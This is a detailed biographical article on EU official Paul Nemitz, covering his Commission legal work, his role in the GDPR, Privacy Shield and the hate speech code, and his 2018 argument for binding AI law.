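# Paul Nemitz: European Commission career, data protection law and the move to AI law

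## Legal training and first posts in the Commission, to 2011

Paul Nemitz is a German lawyer, born in Bonn in 1962, who spent most of his career in the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. From 2011 he was the director in charge of the reform that became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. He later also argued for binding law on artificial intelligence. Many AI systems learn from personal data or use it to make decisions about people, so the GDPR applied to their makers years before the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024.

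### How the Commission works

Almost all EU legislation starts in the Commission, which drafts and proposes laws but cannot pass them. On most subjects, the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, must both agree to adopt a proposal, and both can rewrite it heavily. The Commission also checks that governments apply EU law, and can take them to the EU's courts if they do not.

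When Nemitz was a Commission lawyer, Article 249 of the EC Treaty, reprinted in the Jean Monnet Program's *Teaching Material* (2005), set out several forms of EU law. A regulation applies directly and in full in every member state, like a national statute. A directive binds each state to a result but lets it choose the means, so national parliaments have to write it into their own law, and their versions can differ. The GDPR and the AI Act are both regulations.

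The commissioners, one from each member state, decide together as a college under a president. Each has a policy field and a cabinet, a small private office of advisers the commissioner picks personally. The permanent staff work in departments called directorates-general, or DGs. A director-general heads each DG, and the directors under them run groups of units, where officials do most of the drafting. A principal adviser is also senior, but works on strategy and does not run a department. The Legal Service is separate from the policy departments. Its lawyers check drafts and represent the Commission in court, where the official acting for it is called an agent.

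This structure makes personal credit hard to assign. A proposal passes from a unit to its director and then the director-general, goes to other DGs and the Legal Service for comment, and moves through the cabinets to the college before Parliament and the Council start amending it. The director in charge may shape the text more than almost anyone else without being its sole author.

### Hamburg, Washington and Strasbourg

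Nemitz studied law at Hamburg University and passed the two German state examinations, one taken after university and the other after a period of practical training. The European Commission's *Paul F. NEMITZ*, an official biography from 2017 or later, mentions state examinations "for the Judiciary", while RightsCon's *Paul Nemitz*, a speaker's page from a digital rights conference, says he was admitted to the Bar in Hamburg. These accounts can both be true, because the second examination qualifies candidates for the bench and the bar.

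Nemitz was briefly a teaching assistant at Hamburg in constitutional law and the law of the sea. He then took a Master of Comparative Law at George Washington University in Washington, D.C., on a Fulbright grant. He also passed the first and second cycles of the Strasbourg faculty for comparative law. The German Academic Exchange Service supported him there, according to his biography on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

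None of these biographies gives the dates of his studies or the year he joined the Commission. They also share whole sentences, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The earliest entry in the publication list in the College of Europe's *Paul NEMITZ* is *Europe without Frontiers, A Lawyer's Guide*, a 1989 book published in Washington, on which Nemitz was a contributing editor. The list then has a 1993 chapter on trade in services, in a volume on the European Community's trade policy, and a 1994 article on the Union's external relations in maritime matters. A move to Brussels around 1990 would fit these publications, but that is a guess.

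### Trade, transport, the cabinet and the courts

Before 2011 Nemitz held posts in the directorates-general for Trade, Transport and Maritime Affairs, in the cabinet of Poul Nielson, and in the Legal Service. The biographies list these posts without dates and possibly out of order. Nielson was the commissioner for development cooperation from 1999 to 2004, so Nemitz worked in his cabinet at some point in those years. At least some of the legal work probably came earlier, since Nemitz is named on written arguments in a case that reached the EU's highest court in October 1998.

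He represented the Commission in "numerous cases", according to Boston Global Forum's *Paul Nemitz*. Two judgments that name him concern state aid, meaning subsidies or other advantages that a government gives to selected companies. The EU treaties generally forbid such aid where it distorts competition and affects trade between member states, with exceptions that the Commission polices. Governments must notify the Commission of new aid in advance, and it can order them to recover aid they paid illegally, a more direct power over national governments than it has in most areas of EU law.

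The more important of the two judgments is the European Court of Justice's *PreussenElektra AG v Schleswag AG* (2001), which arose from a dispute over who should pay for wind power in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. A German law of 1990 required electricity suppliers to buy all the renewable power produced in their area at a minimum price, which for wind and solar power was 90% of the average price that final customers paid. Wind power grew from 0.77% of the regional supplier Schleswag's electricity sales in 1991 to an estimated 15% in 1998, and the extra cost rose from 5.8 million to 111.5 million German marks a year. Under a 1998 amendment, once renewable power exceeded 5% of a supplier's sales, the upstream network operator had to reimburse the excess cost. Schleswag's upstream operator was PreussenElektra, which also owned 65.3% of the company. PreussenElektra paid an instalment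 under reservation, then sued in Kiel for the return of 500,000 marks.

The Kiel court asked the Court of Justice whether the scheme was state aid. If it was, and the 1998 amendment had altered it, the Kiel judges were prepared to set the altered scheme aside and order repayment. The answer would also determine whether governments could make private companies pay for green electricity without putting the arrangement under the Commission's control.

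The Commission, with Nemitz and V. Kreuschitz as its agents, argued for a wide definition of state aid. Its fallback argument was that aid should include support that the state orders but private companies finance, because the ban on state aid would otherwise lose its effect. The Court had already held that governments must not undermine the treaty's competition rules for companies, and the Commission argued by analogy with that reading. The Court rejected the analogy because those rules address only companies and had to be supplemented to cover governments, whereas the state aid article addresses governments directly. It held that only advantages that come directly or indirectly from state resources count as aid. Obliging one private company to buy from another transfers no state money, even though the purchases would reduce the buyers' profits and therefore the state's tax receipts.

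The Commission clearly lost on the definition of aid. The Court also held that the scheme did not breach the rules on free movement of goods, although it favoured power from German producers. Germany had meanwhile replaced the law in March 2000 with one containing a similar purchase obligation, so the ruling mattered well beyond the original dispute.

Italy v Commission was a more ordinary dispute, over subsidised loans and vehicle leasing that the north-eastern region of Friuli-Venezia Giulia gave its own road hauliers under laws of 1981 and 1985. The budget for the leasing aid alone was about €11.8 million between 1985 and 1995, spread over 1,691 successful applications. In July 1997 the Commission found that much of this was illegal aid that Italy had never notified, and ordered Italy to recover it with interest. Italy sued. One of its complaints, recorded in the European Court of Justice's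 *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2004), was that the Commission had pointed to a mere possibility of an effect on trade and had shown no concrete risk to competition. The dispute was therefore partly about how much the Commission must prove before it can order a government to recover aid.

Some of the hauliers brought their own actions in the lower EU court, which in June 2000 annulled only the part of the decision on aid granted after 1 July 1990 to firms working solely within Italy. The Commission accepted this and dropped that part of its defence against Italy, leaving the Court of Justice to rule on the aid to international hauliers.

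These records confirm that Nemitz litigated for the Commission, but they do not show him speaking at a hearing. In the Italian case, he and P. Stancanelli were the agents of record, and a colleague, V. Di Bucci, spoke at the hearing in March 2003. The PreussenElektra judgment names the agents for the written observations but not who spoke for the Commission at the hearing in June 2000.

### What he wrote about

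His publications cover the same subjects. In 2000 he published commentaries on the state aid rules for rail, road and inland waterway transport and on those for shipping. In German legal practice, a commentary is a reference work that explains a law article by article for judges and practitioners. He wrote the entry on fisheries policy for a commentary on the EU treaties in 2003 and again in 2006. The law of the sea was the longest-running subject of his early career, starting with the teaching job in Hamburg and including the 1994 article on maritime relations, the fisheries entries and the post in Maritime Affairs.

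In his work on state aid, he seems to have cared about procedure at least as much as economics. A paper for an October 1999 conference at the Court of Justice dealt with how the lower EU court protects people and companies involved in aid cases, and attributed a constitutional responsibility to that court. In 2007 he edited a volume on how aid rules work in practice, from the first plan to grant aid to the recovery of illegal aid, including the role of national courts and law. A 2008 essay set out the questions lawyers need to ask about economic analysis. He later covered remedies and enforcement in a commentary on the GDPR.

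The other large subject of his writing was the Commission itself. Before the 1999 European elections he argued in the journal *Internationale Politik* for the indirect election of the Commission's president. The next year he asked, in the title of an article in *Europarecht*, whether the Commission was moving from the collegiate principle, under which commissioners decide as equals, to a presidential regime, in which the president leads them. The question was still current in 2004, when José Manuel Barroso, about to take office as president, promised "leadership, vision and collegiality". Reichel, Jonas and Maurer (2004), in *Die zukünftige EU-Kommission*, wanted those slogans turned quickly into concrete goals. Nemitz wrote further pieces on how the Commission takes office and how to reform it, and by 2008 he was annotating the treaty articles on the Commission for a standard German commentary.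 Because he worked for the Commission, he had inside knowledge of its powers and, presumably, a point of view on them.

The College of Europe's selected list of his publications includes nothing on data protection or digital technology from before 2011. The closest item to his later field is a 2006 commentary on police and judicial cooperation in criminal matters. He came to the data protection reform as a generalist in EU law with a lot of experience with court documents, and had apparently published nothing on privacy.

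### The Social Democrats and the ministry in Kiel

Nemitz has long had ties to Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD). In February 2004 he wrote an expert opinion on Europe for a working group of SPD members of the federal parliament on modernising German federalism. He sits on the SPD's committee for media and internet policy, which is attached to the party's board in Berlin. AMLD's *Paul Nemitz*, a biography from a machine-learning conference, lists that seat while he was a Commission official. The European Commission's CV also lists him on the scientific council of the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats. In late 2017 he published eleven theses on renewing social democracy in *Neue Gesellschaft/Frankfurter Hefte*, a social democratic journal. The biographies do not give the date he joined the party.

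In 2005 he nearly left the Commission because of those ties. In the Schleswig-Holstein state election on 20 February, the SPD won 29 of the 69 seats and the Greens won 4. Heide Simonis, the SPD politician who had led the state since 1993, planned to stay on with a minority government of the two parties. It would rely on the South Schleswig Voters' Association, which represents the Danish and Frisian minorities and whose 2 seats would give it a majority of one. On 15 March a *Der Spiegel* headline announced Nemitz as the new economics minister.

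Two days after the headline, the state parliament voted by secret ballot on whether Simonis should remain head of government, and the vote was tied at 34 each. Someone in the supposed majority had abstained, and nobody has established who. The SPD then entered a coalition under the conservative leader Peter Harry Carstensen, who replaced Simonis on 27 April, and Nemitz never took office.

Nemitz's experience suited the job. He had worked on transport, shipping and subsidies for years, and the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Plenarprotokoll 15/113* (2004), the record of a sitting in April 2004, gives Bernd Rohwer's title as minister for economics, labour and transport. The choice was awkward, though, because Nemitz had been an agent for the Commission in the PreussenElektra case. The Commission argued for treating such schemes as state aid, while Schleswig-Holstein, then already under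 Simonis, had joined the proceedings to defend the wind power law. That evidently did not rule him out. By November 2005 the minister was Dietrich Austermann, as the Landtag's records show, and his portfolio had grown to include science.

In 2011 Nemitz moved within the Commission to its justice department, where he became Director for Fundamental Rights and Citizens' Rights. His responsibilities included data protection.

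## Director for Fundamental Rights, 2011 to 2017: the GDPR and dealings with US technology companies

Nemitz took over data protection in 2011, and his other subjects included the free movement of people, the fight against hate speech and racism, and the rights of the child, according to the European Commission's *CV Paul Nemitz* (2013). The reform of data protection law had already begun. The law then in force was a directive from 1995, and the national laws implementing it differed. In 2007 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, had said that changing the directive was unavoidable, and in November 2010 the Commission published its plans for a new law.

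At a privacy conference in Cologne in November 2011, Nemitz announced that the Commission wanted to replace the directive with a regulation. According to *German Data Protection Association Issues Report on Uniform Data Protection Law*, the law firm Hunton's account of the event, his reasons were that one text would make the law less complex and could help to standardise the rules across the EU.

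### Four years of negotiation

In November 2011 Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner, sent her colleagues a draft of the GDPR in which Article 42 restricted the transfer of user data to foreign authorities. According to EUobserver, a transfer would have required a legal basis, such as a mutual legal assistance agreement, and permission from a data protection authority. Statewatch's *EU-USA data surveillance*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the full college of commissioners deleted the article after American lobbying. The Commission adopted its proposal without the article on 25 January 2012. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency was getting from American internet companies. Parliament then put a version of the article back, and a softer one survives as Article 48 of the GDPR.

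The lobbying continued after the proposal was published. Silicon UK's *European Commission Fights 'Scaremongering' Data Privacy Lobbyists* names Amazon, BT, eBay, Facebook and Yahoo, along with the US government, among those who wanted changes. The proposed fines, up to 2% of a company's annual turnover, caused particular alarm. Some of the objections were wrong. In December 2012 the US ambassador to the EU, William Kennard, told a Brussels conference that companies would always need explicit consent to use personal data. Access Now's *FOIA documents reveal intensity of US lobbying against the DPR* points out that consent was only one of six permitted grounds. Reding rebuked Kennard directly.

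Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, was Parliament's rapporteur for the bill, the member who steers it through and negotiates on Parliament's behalf. He had to deal with about 4,000 amendments, according to *Esta es la plataforma política en la que se negocian los problemas*, a Cineuropa interview with the director of a documentary about the law. Parliament adopted its position on 12 March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. The national governments took until 15 June 2015 to agree on theirs, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2015).

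*EU Data Protection Reform* (Dresner, 2014) reports on a panel in Brussels on 5 November 2014, where Germany's data protection commissioner was optimistic that the reform would be finished in 2015, but Nemitz feared that it might not be. He attributed the delay to politics and wanted "political leadership to make things acceptable". He assured German officials, who were worried about their public-sector rules, that the regulation would not force Germany to abolish any law. He also pointed out that the Council could settle one of the main disputes by qualified majority, so no single government could block a decision.

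Negotiators reached a deal on the GDPR in December 2015. Parliament gave its final approval on 14 April 2016 (von Grafenstein, 2016, *Data protection for the digital age*), and the regulation has applied since 25 May 2018.

### The parts that reach AI

The GDPR does not mention artificial intelligence, though Nemitz later called it the first AI law. It applies to AI mainly through Article 4, which defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Even without a name, location data or an online identifier is enough if someone could use it, alone or with other information, to single a person out. A developer that trains a model on web pages about living people is therefore processing personal data and needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing.

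Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the refusal of an online loan application. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in, give their own view and contest the result. In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder for companies to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

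Two other articles apply before anyone has been harmed. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires an organisation to build in safeguards when designing a system and to set the defaults so that it uses only the data each purpose needs. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation has to describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how it will address them. An assessment is always compulsory, for example, for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. If the risk stays high despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult its regulator before starting.

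Fines come in two tiers. For the more serious breaches, including breaches of Article 22, the ceiling is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of Articles 25 and 35, it is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €2 billion for unlawful automated decisions and up to €1 billion for skipping an impact assessment. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 4% is €4 million, so the €20 million ceiling applies.

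### Who made the GDPR

Admirers have called Nemitz the architect of the GDPR, and FutureLaw, a conference with Nemitz on its programme in May 2026, billed him as the regulation's "Godfather". In his official biography, the European Commission called him the "lead Director". The lead director on a bill supervises the drafting, responds to objections from other departments and, once Parliament and the Council start amending, helps decide which changes the Commission can accept.

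Several other people have comparable claims to credit for the GDPR. Reding put the proposal to the college of commissioners and defended it in public for two years. Her chief of staff, Martin Selmayr, played "a key role" in preparing the regulation, according to the European Commission (2023), and The Perspective's *The case of the EU's Martin Selmayr* (2018) credits him with having "made the EU shine with the GDPR". Selmayr also co-edited the legal commentary in which Nemitz explained the articles on remedies, liability and fines. IDFA's *Democracy* (2015), the festival's page on the documentary about the negotiations, centres on Albrecht, who is often called the father of the GDPR.

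The sources conflict most directly on who negotiated the GDPR for the Commission. A biography published by the Vrije Universiteit Brussel credits Nemitz with having "led negotiations". But Privacy Conference 2018's *Bruno Gencarelli* names Gencarelli, an official in the same DG, as head of the Commission's delegation in the talks with Parliament and the Council. Both texts are speakers' biographies, which speakers usually supply themselves. The two accounts are compatible if Nemitz was responsible for the file and Gencarelli did most of the negotiating in person, which would be a normal division of labour between a director and a senior official below him.

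The text of the GDPR is better evidence of his role. The broad definition of personal data and the limits on automated decisions go back to the 1995 directive. Data protection by design and compulsory impact assessments were in the Commission's 2012 proposal, and Nemitz can fairly claim some of the credit for them. The 4% ceiling on fines was a compromise between the 2% the Commission had proposed and the 5% Parliament had voted for. The Council reworked the "one-stop shop", under which a company active in several countries deals mainly with one regulator. Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, who chaired the group of national regulators, said at the November 2014 panel that they had opposed the Commission's version and preferred the more decentralised one taking shape in the Council.

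"Lead director" accurately describes Nemitz's role in the GDPR, and "architect" is defensible if it means one of several. "Godfather" is a compliment rather than a description. He oversaw the drafting, but the College of Commissioners could overrule him and did so when it removed an entire article.

### The right to be forgotten in New York

The 2012 proposal included a "right to be forgotten", and the Court of Justice found a version of it in the old directive before the new law was adopted. In *Google Spain* (May 2014), the Court ruled for a Spanish man whose name, when searched on Google, brought up 1998 newspaper notices about his debts. It held that Google is itself responsible for the personal data in its search results. People can ask Google to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public has a stronger interest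 in finding it. The original page can stay online. Article 17 of the GDPR contains a general right to have data erased, with an exception for freedom of expression.

On 11 March 2015, Nemitz argued in an Intelligence Squared U.S. debate in New York that the United States should adopt a right to be forgotten. The law professor Eric Posner was his partner. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School and Andrew McLaughlin, the chief executive of Digg and a former director of public policy at Google, argued against them.

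Nemitz's main argument was political. *The right to be forgotten from Google?* (Roberts, 2015) reports that he warned that companies were collecting and selling data about everything people do, and that he said Europe's history showed that dictatorships depend on constant surveillance and the elimination of private life. He and Posner added that American law already lets some of the past be forgotten, for example through its rules on credit reports. Nemitz also stressed that the European right to be forgotten removes only links, and that public figures usually fail to get them removed.

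Zittrain answered that this was like leaving a book in the library but having to "set fire to the catalog". McLaughlin thought the Court's criteria were hopelessly vague and said they favoured well-connected elites. Both attacked the procedure, under which Google has to judge each request and can easily grant it, but risks an expensive legal dispute if it refuses. This was probably their best point, because it holds even if one accepts everything Nemitz said about surveillance. It is also hard to see how removing links to old news would stop a company or a government from collecting data.

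Before the debate, 36% of the audience supported the motion, 26% opposed it and 38% were undecided, according to Stanford CIS. Afterwards, 35% supported it and 56% opposed it. Posner, who argued for the motion with Nemitz, admitted in *Debate about the right to be forgotten* that they had lost badly, and praised Nemitz's "extraordinarily deep knowledge of privacy matters".

### Safe Harbor and the Privacy Shield

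EU law allows personal data to leave the Union freely only if the Commission has found, in an adequacy decision, that the destination protects it well enough. In 2000 the Commission approved a scheme called Safe Harbor for the United States, which has no general privacy law for companies. American companies could join by declaring that they followed a set of privacy principles. Snowden's disclosures undermined the scheme because these declarations did not bind US intelligence agencies.

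In January 2014 the Commission began talks with Washington on strengthening Safe Harbor, according to the European Commission (2016). Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who later founded the privacy group noyb, had by then complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook could not keep his data safe from American surveillance. His case reached the Court of Justice, which struck down the scheme on 6 October 2015. The Court found that the Commission had never properly established that American law offered protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violated the core of the right to privacy. About 4,500 American companies had relied on the scheme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EU diplomat*.

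Nemitz was the lead director for the talks on a replacement, and Gencarelli was again one of the lead negotiators. Hunton reported that Nemitz, speaking at a conference days before the deal, hoped for an agreement by the evening of 1 February 2016; the two sides reached one a day later. Under the new arrangement, the Privacy Shield, companies still certified themselves, but against stricter principles. The US government gave written assurances that it would limit surveillance, and an ombudsperson in the State Department would handle Europeans' complaints about that surveillance. The two sides would review the arrangement every year.

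Schrems called the Privacy Shield "a soft update of Safe Harbor". Schrems (2016) pointed out that its commercial principles on notice and choice restricted only changes of purpose and the passing of data to third parties, not ordinary collection, storage and profiling. He argued that the negotiators could have asked for European-style rules, since no American law prevented companies from promising more. Regulators also had doubts. At a parliamentary hearing covered in IAPP's *Privacy Shield's validity debated in European Parliament*, Falque-Pierrotin asked about limits on how long companies could keep data and whether EU citizens could use the complaint procedures in practice. In May the European Data Protection Supervisor, Giovanni Buttarelli, issued a critical opinion. Meyer (2016), in *Crucial U.S. Privacy Deal Won't Stand Up In Court*, summed it up as a verdict that the deal was a dud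 as it stood.

The Commission defended the deal by saying it had used the 2015 judgment as its guide. Tiina Astola, Nemitz's director-general, told the hearing that the deal had overcome several of Safe Harbor's weaknesses. IAPP's *Commission, Commerce announce new EU-US data transfer agreement* quoted Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner since late 2014, as saying, "This new scheme will withstand any assessment from a legal point of view." Intellectual Property Watch's *Privacy Shield May Not Be Schrems-Proof But Passage Expected* (2016) reported that Germany and France filed declarations of concern but wanted to "give it a chance", while four other states, including Austria, abstained. The Commission adopted the decision on 12 July 2016.

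The critics were proved right in July 2020, when the Court struck down the Privacy Shield with immediate effect in a second case that grew out of Schrems's complaint. It found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not enforce their rights against the US authorities in court. The ombudsperson did not make up for this, because the office was not independent enough of the government and could not bind the intelligence agencies. The Court left in place standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made contract terms for exporting data, but told exporters to check whether the destination country's law makes them ineffective. Bruegel's *New challenges to transfers of personal data from the EU* warned that this might block many transfers to the United States in practice.

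Nemitz was only partly to blame. The main defects were in American surveillance law, which Commission officials could not change. But the Commission chose to certify that law as adequate after its own data protection supervisor had warned against doing so.

The successor, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, rests on President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2022 and an adequacy decision of July 2023, both discussed in ICLE's *Schrems III*. The order limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and it replaced the ombudsperson with a Data Protection Review Court inside the US executive branch. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the adequacy decision, arguing among other things that the review court is not independent. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice in October. The framework was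 still in force at that point. Nemitz has since called for data flows to the United States to be suspended.

### The code of conduct on hate speech

Nemitz took a different approach to hate speech, a voluntary agreement with the companies. He was the lead director for negotiating the code of conduct that the Commission agreed with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Google's YouTube on 31 May 2016. Services that joined later include Instagram, Snapchat, Dailymotion, TikTok and LinkedIn, according to the European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*.

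The companies agreed to have rules against hate speech, to review most valid notices within 24 hours, and to remove or block the content "if necessary". They also promised to train staff and work with "trusted flaggers", organisations with experience in reporting such content. The code set no penalties. Inciting hatred or violence against racial, ethnic or religious groups was already a crime under EU rules from 2008, which governments had to enforce through their own courts.

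Two digital rights groups, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, left the Commission's forum with internet companies the same day. They said the Commission had "systematically excluded" civil society from the negotiations and that the code put the companies' terms of service ahead of the law (Fortune, 2016). EDRi then obtained the drafts and letters, and concluded in *New documents reveal the truth behind the Hate Speech Code* (2016) that the Commission had wanted clear cases removed within 24 hours but the companies had agreed only to review them. The companies would also check each post against their own terms first, and consider the law only if those terms did not cover it. A platform could therefore delete lawful speech without anyone testing the decision against fundamental rights. EDRi does not name Nemitz, but its account reflects poorly on the Commission's bargaining. Its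 objection resembles the one Zittrain and McLaughlin had made in New York, that a private company ends up deciding what people may find or say.

Organisations across the EU checked compliance by reporting content they considered illegal and recording how the companies responded. The averages rose quickly and then fell back.

| Results published | Notices assessed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
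|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The first round covered 600 notices in nine countries, according to the European Commission (2016). By 2022 the number had risen to 3,634. YouTube removed 90.4% of what the organisations reported that year, and Twitter removed 45.4%. A higher removal rate is not necessarily better, because some of the reported posts may have been lawful. Facebook disputed 15.5% of its notices. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that removal rates differed by 25.4 percentage points between notices sent through the special channels for trusted flaggers and those sent through channels open to everyone, so the averages probably overstate how often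 platforms removed posts that ordinary users reported.

Monitoring then stopped while the Commission and the companies renegotiated the code to fit the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A revised version came under that law in January 2025. Joining is still voluntary, but seven of the twelve signatories, the largest platforms, must now have their commitments independently audited every year. Regulators can also use the code as a benchmark for judging whether those platforms are meeting their legal duty to reduce risks.

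The first test under the new rules ran in November and December 2025. Only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices, and they reviewed most of them within 24 hours, as promised, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). All except X disputed a significant share of the notices or classed them as errors. The method has changed too much to compare these results with earlier rounds.

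### The Whistleblower Directive

In later biographies, the College of Europe and Tech Policy Press both call Nemitz the lead director for the Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law at work. The Commission proposed the directive in April 2018, a year after he left the director post in April 2017, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in October 2019. The International Institute of Communications, in an earlier biography written while he was principal adviser, credits him with the data protection reform, the Privacy Shield and the hate speech code but does not mention whistleblowers.

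Nemitz may have contributed to the early work on the whistleblower directive. The Commission opened a public consultation on protecting whistleblowers in March 2017, a few weeks before he changed jobs, and he stayed in the same directorate-general afterwards. But he was no longer a director when the Commission proposed the directive or during the negotiations, so "lead Director" overstates his role unless it refers only to the preparations.

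## Principal adviser, 2017 to 2025: from data protection to the case for binding AI law

In April 2017 Nemitz left the directorate and became principal adviser in the same DG. The European Commission's biography dates the appointment to 16 April, and Boston Global Forum's dates it to 12 April. Both may be right. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 2208th meeting of the Commission* (2017) show that the commissioners met on 12 April, so they could have appointed him then and he could have started four days later. In 2016 they appointed a new director-general on 12 April, and she took up her post on the 16th, according to Agence Europe's *Two new directorate general appointments* (2016).

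His new subject was "strategic issues of Justice Policy and the Digital Transition", according to a biography on the Auschwitz Institute's website. From 2018 on, much of his publication list is about AI and democracy.

Nemitz wrote in a personal capacity, and a note at the end of his best-known paper states that he was "expressing his own opinion and not necessarily that of the European Commission". But the first page gives his Commission address and email, and some readers took the paper as a sign that AI regulation was coming. The journalist Kevin Townsend read it that way in SecurityWeek's *The Starter Pistol Has Been Fired for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Europe*, though he noted that these were not official views.

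The AI Act came from another department, DG CONNECT, which Euronews (2024) describes as responsible for regulating digital technologies. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2024) assigns that department €760,000 a year for staff to run the law. Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* names Gabriele Mazzini as the Act's lead author. Nemitz's College of Europe biography lists him as the lead director on five other files but mentions no role in the AI Act. Since his biographies readily credit him for other work, he probably had no formal role in this law. He may have commented on drafts through his own DG, but any such comments would be internal.

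### The 2018 paper

In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018), an opinion piece for a Royal Society journal, Nemitz asked which problems of AI a democracy can leave to ethics and which need enforceable laws. He credited Alexander Schiff of Berlin with "important elements" of the article.

The argument starts with corporate power. Nemitz borrowed the label "frightful five" from *The New York Times* for Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, and described four sources of their power:

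1. They have enough money to buy start-ups and to fund lobbying, research, journalism and civil society.
2. They control the services through which voters get political news and candidates reach voters, and they take the advertising revenue that used to pay for newspapers.
3. They profile people from their behaviour online and offline.
4. They dominate AI, especially the expensive work of turning research into commercial products.

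He wanted readers to consider these together, because a company that already has the profiles and the audience can use AI to strengthen its position and enter new markets. He also wrote that Google and Facebook were taking more than 80% of the new advertising revenue that had once supported the press, but the articles he cited cover only online advertising.

In 1996 the internet activist John Perry Barlow declared that governments had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Nemitz saw the same attitude in Google's conflict with copyright law over scanned books, Uber's conflict with transport law, Apple's €13 billion of unpaid tax in Ireland, and the misleading information Facebook gave the Commission about its purchase of WhatsApp, for which it was fined €110 million. Internet companies had asked for leniency because their industry was young. He objected that companies investing billions were now making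 the same argument for AI.

He gave most space to *Google Spain*, the right to be forgotten case. Google had disputed that its search engine processed personal data, which Nemitz took as a claim that automation relieved it of responsibility. The Court disagreed with Google, and Nemitz read the data protection judgment broadly, as a precedent against anyone who blames an autonomous system for its output.

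"Lawless" is the wrong word for much of this history. Existing laws already covered Uber, Apple, Facebook and Google, and courts or the Commission applied them, though late. American courts eventually found Google's book scanning lawful. The examples support stricter enforcement at least as much as they support new legislation.

Companies had meanwhile begun to finance work on AI ethics, which Nemitz called "a move of genius" because it delayed work on law. By December 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield had counted ten ethics codes for AI. Nemitz gave no direct evidence that the companies intended this delay. His main objection, which does not depend on their motives, is that voters have not approved ethics codes and courts cannot enforce them against companies that ignore them.

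He used the principle of essentiality to decide what belongs in a law. Under this constitutional rule, a parliament must itself legislate on any matter that is essential because it concerns fundamental rights or is important to the state. He asked first whether a problem with AI touched such a matter, and then whether existing law dealt with it adequately. He thought the GDPR was enough for personal data, and he was optimistic about EU law on discrimination and consumer protection. He left the question of whether liability law could cope with autonomous systems to an expert group that the Commission was convening. He did see a need for a new law on machines taking part in political debate, since nothing obliged anyone to reveal that a speaker was a machine.

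The principle supports his case less than he suggests. It mainly stops the executive from deciding important matters without parliament, as in the British ruling he cited, which gave Westminster a say on Brexit. Concluding that parliament must regulate private companies takes a further step, and the principle does not determine what the rules should be.

### Is law too slow and too vague?

Nemitz called the GDPR the first legislation for AI partly because he had already heard all the objections to an AI law during the GDPR negotiations. One objection was that law cannot keep up with technology. He replied that a technology-neutral law can cover new inventions without amendment. For example, Facebook researchers had just published a tool that maps 5,000 points on a moving human body. If such a tool can identify people from behind by their shape and movement, body shape becomes personal data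 and the GDPR applies to it.

Another objection was that laws are too imprecise for complex technology. He answered that democratic laws are compromises, written for people to apply and judges to interpret. Demanding that they be as precise as software code was, he argued, "simply anti-democratic". He recalled that lobbyists had criticised the GDPR drafts both for giving too little legal certainty and for being too prescriptive, and concluded that they wanted no law at all.

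His answer on speed has only partly held up. The 2023 ruling on credit scores extended an old rule to a newer practice. But the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate regime for general-purpose models, and Parliament and the Council had to add one during the negotiations, after ChatGPT's release. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* similarly warns that AI development will not slow down to match the pace of society's deliberations about it. His answer on vagueness is a sound defence of democratic compromise, but a small company still has to pay a lawyer to find out what a vague duty requires.

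Critics in SecurityWeek raised other objections to the paper. Raj Minhas of PARC, a Xerox research company, asked whether the navigation algorithm in a robot vacuum cleaner needed to be regulated. He also complained that Nemitz ignored the good the internet had done and treated the companies as "shady cabals", when their own employees were pressing them to behave ethically. Nathan Wenzler of the consultancy Moss Adams accepted that some law on liability was inevitable, but doubted that regulators could keep up and preferred to rely on companies' ethics in the meantime. Kenneth Sanford of the software company Dataiku thought governments could regulate the data that goes into AI but not the algorithms.

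The vacuum cleaner example rests mostly on a misunderstanding, because Nemitz tied his toughest duties to public power, politics and widely used services. But Minhas was right that the paper barely weighs benefits, which makes it easy to favour precaution. The point about employees does not answer Nemitz, who had acknowledged that many of them had good intentions but complained that the public could not hold their employers to their promises.

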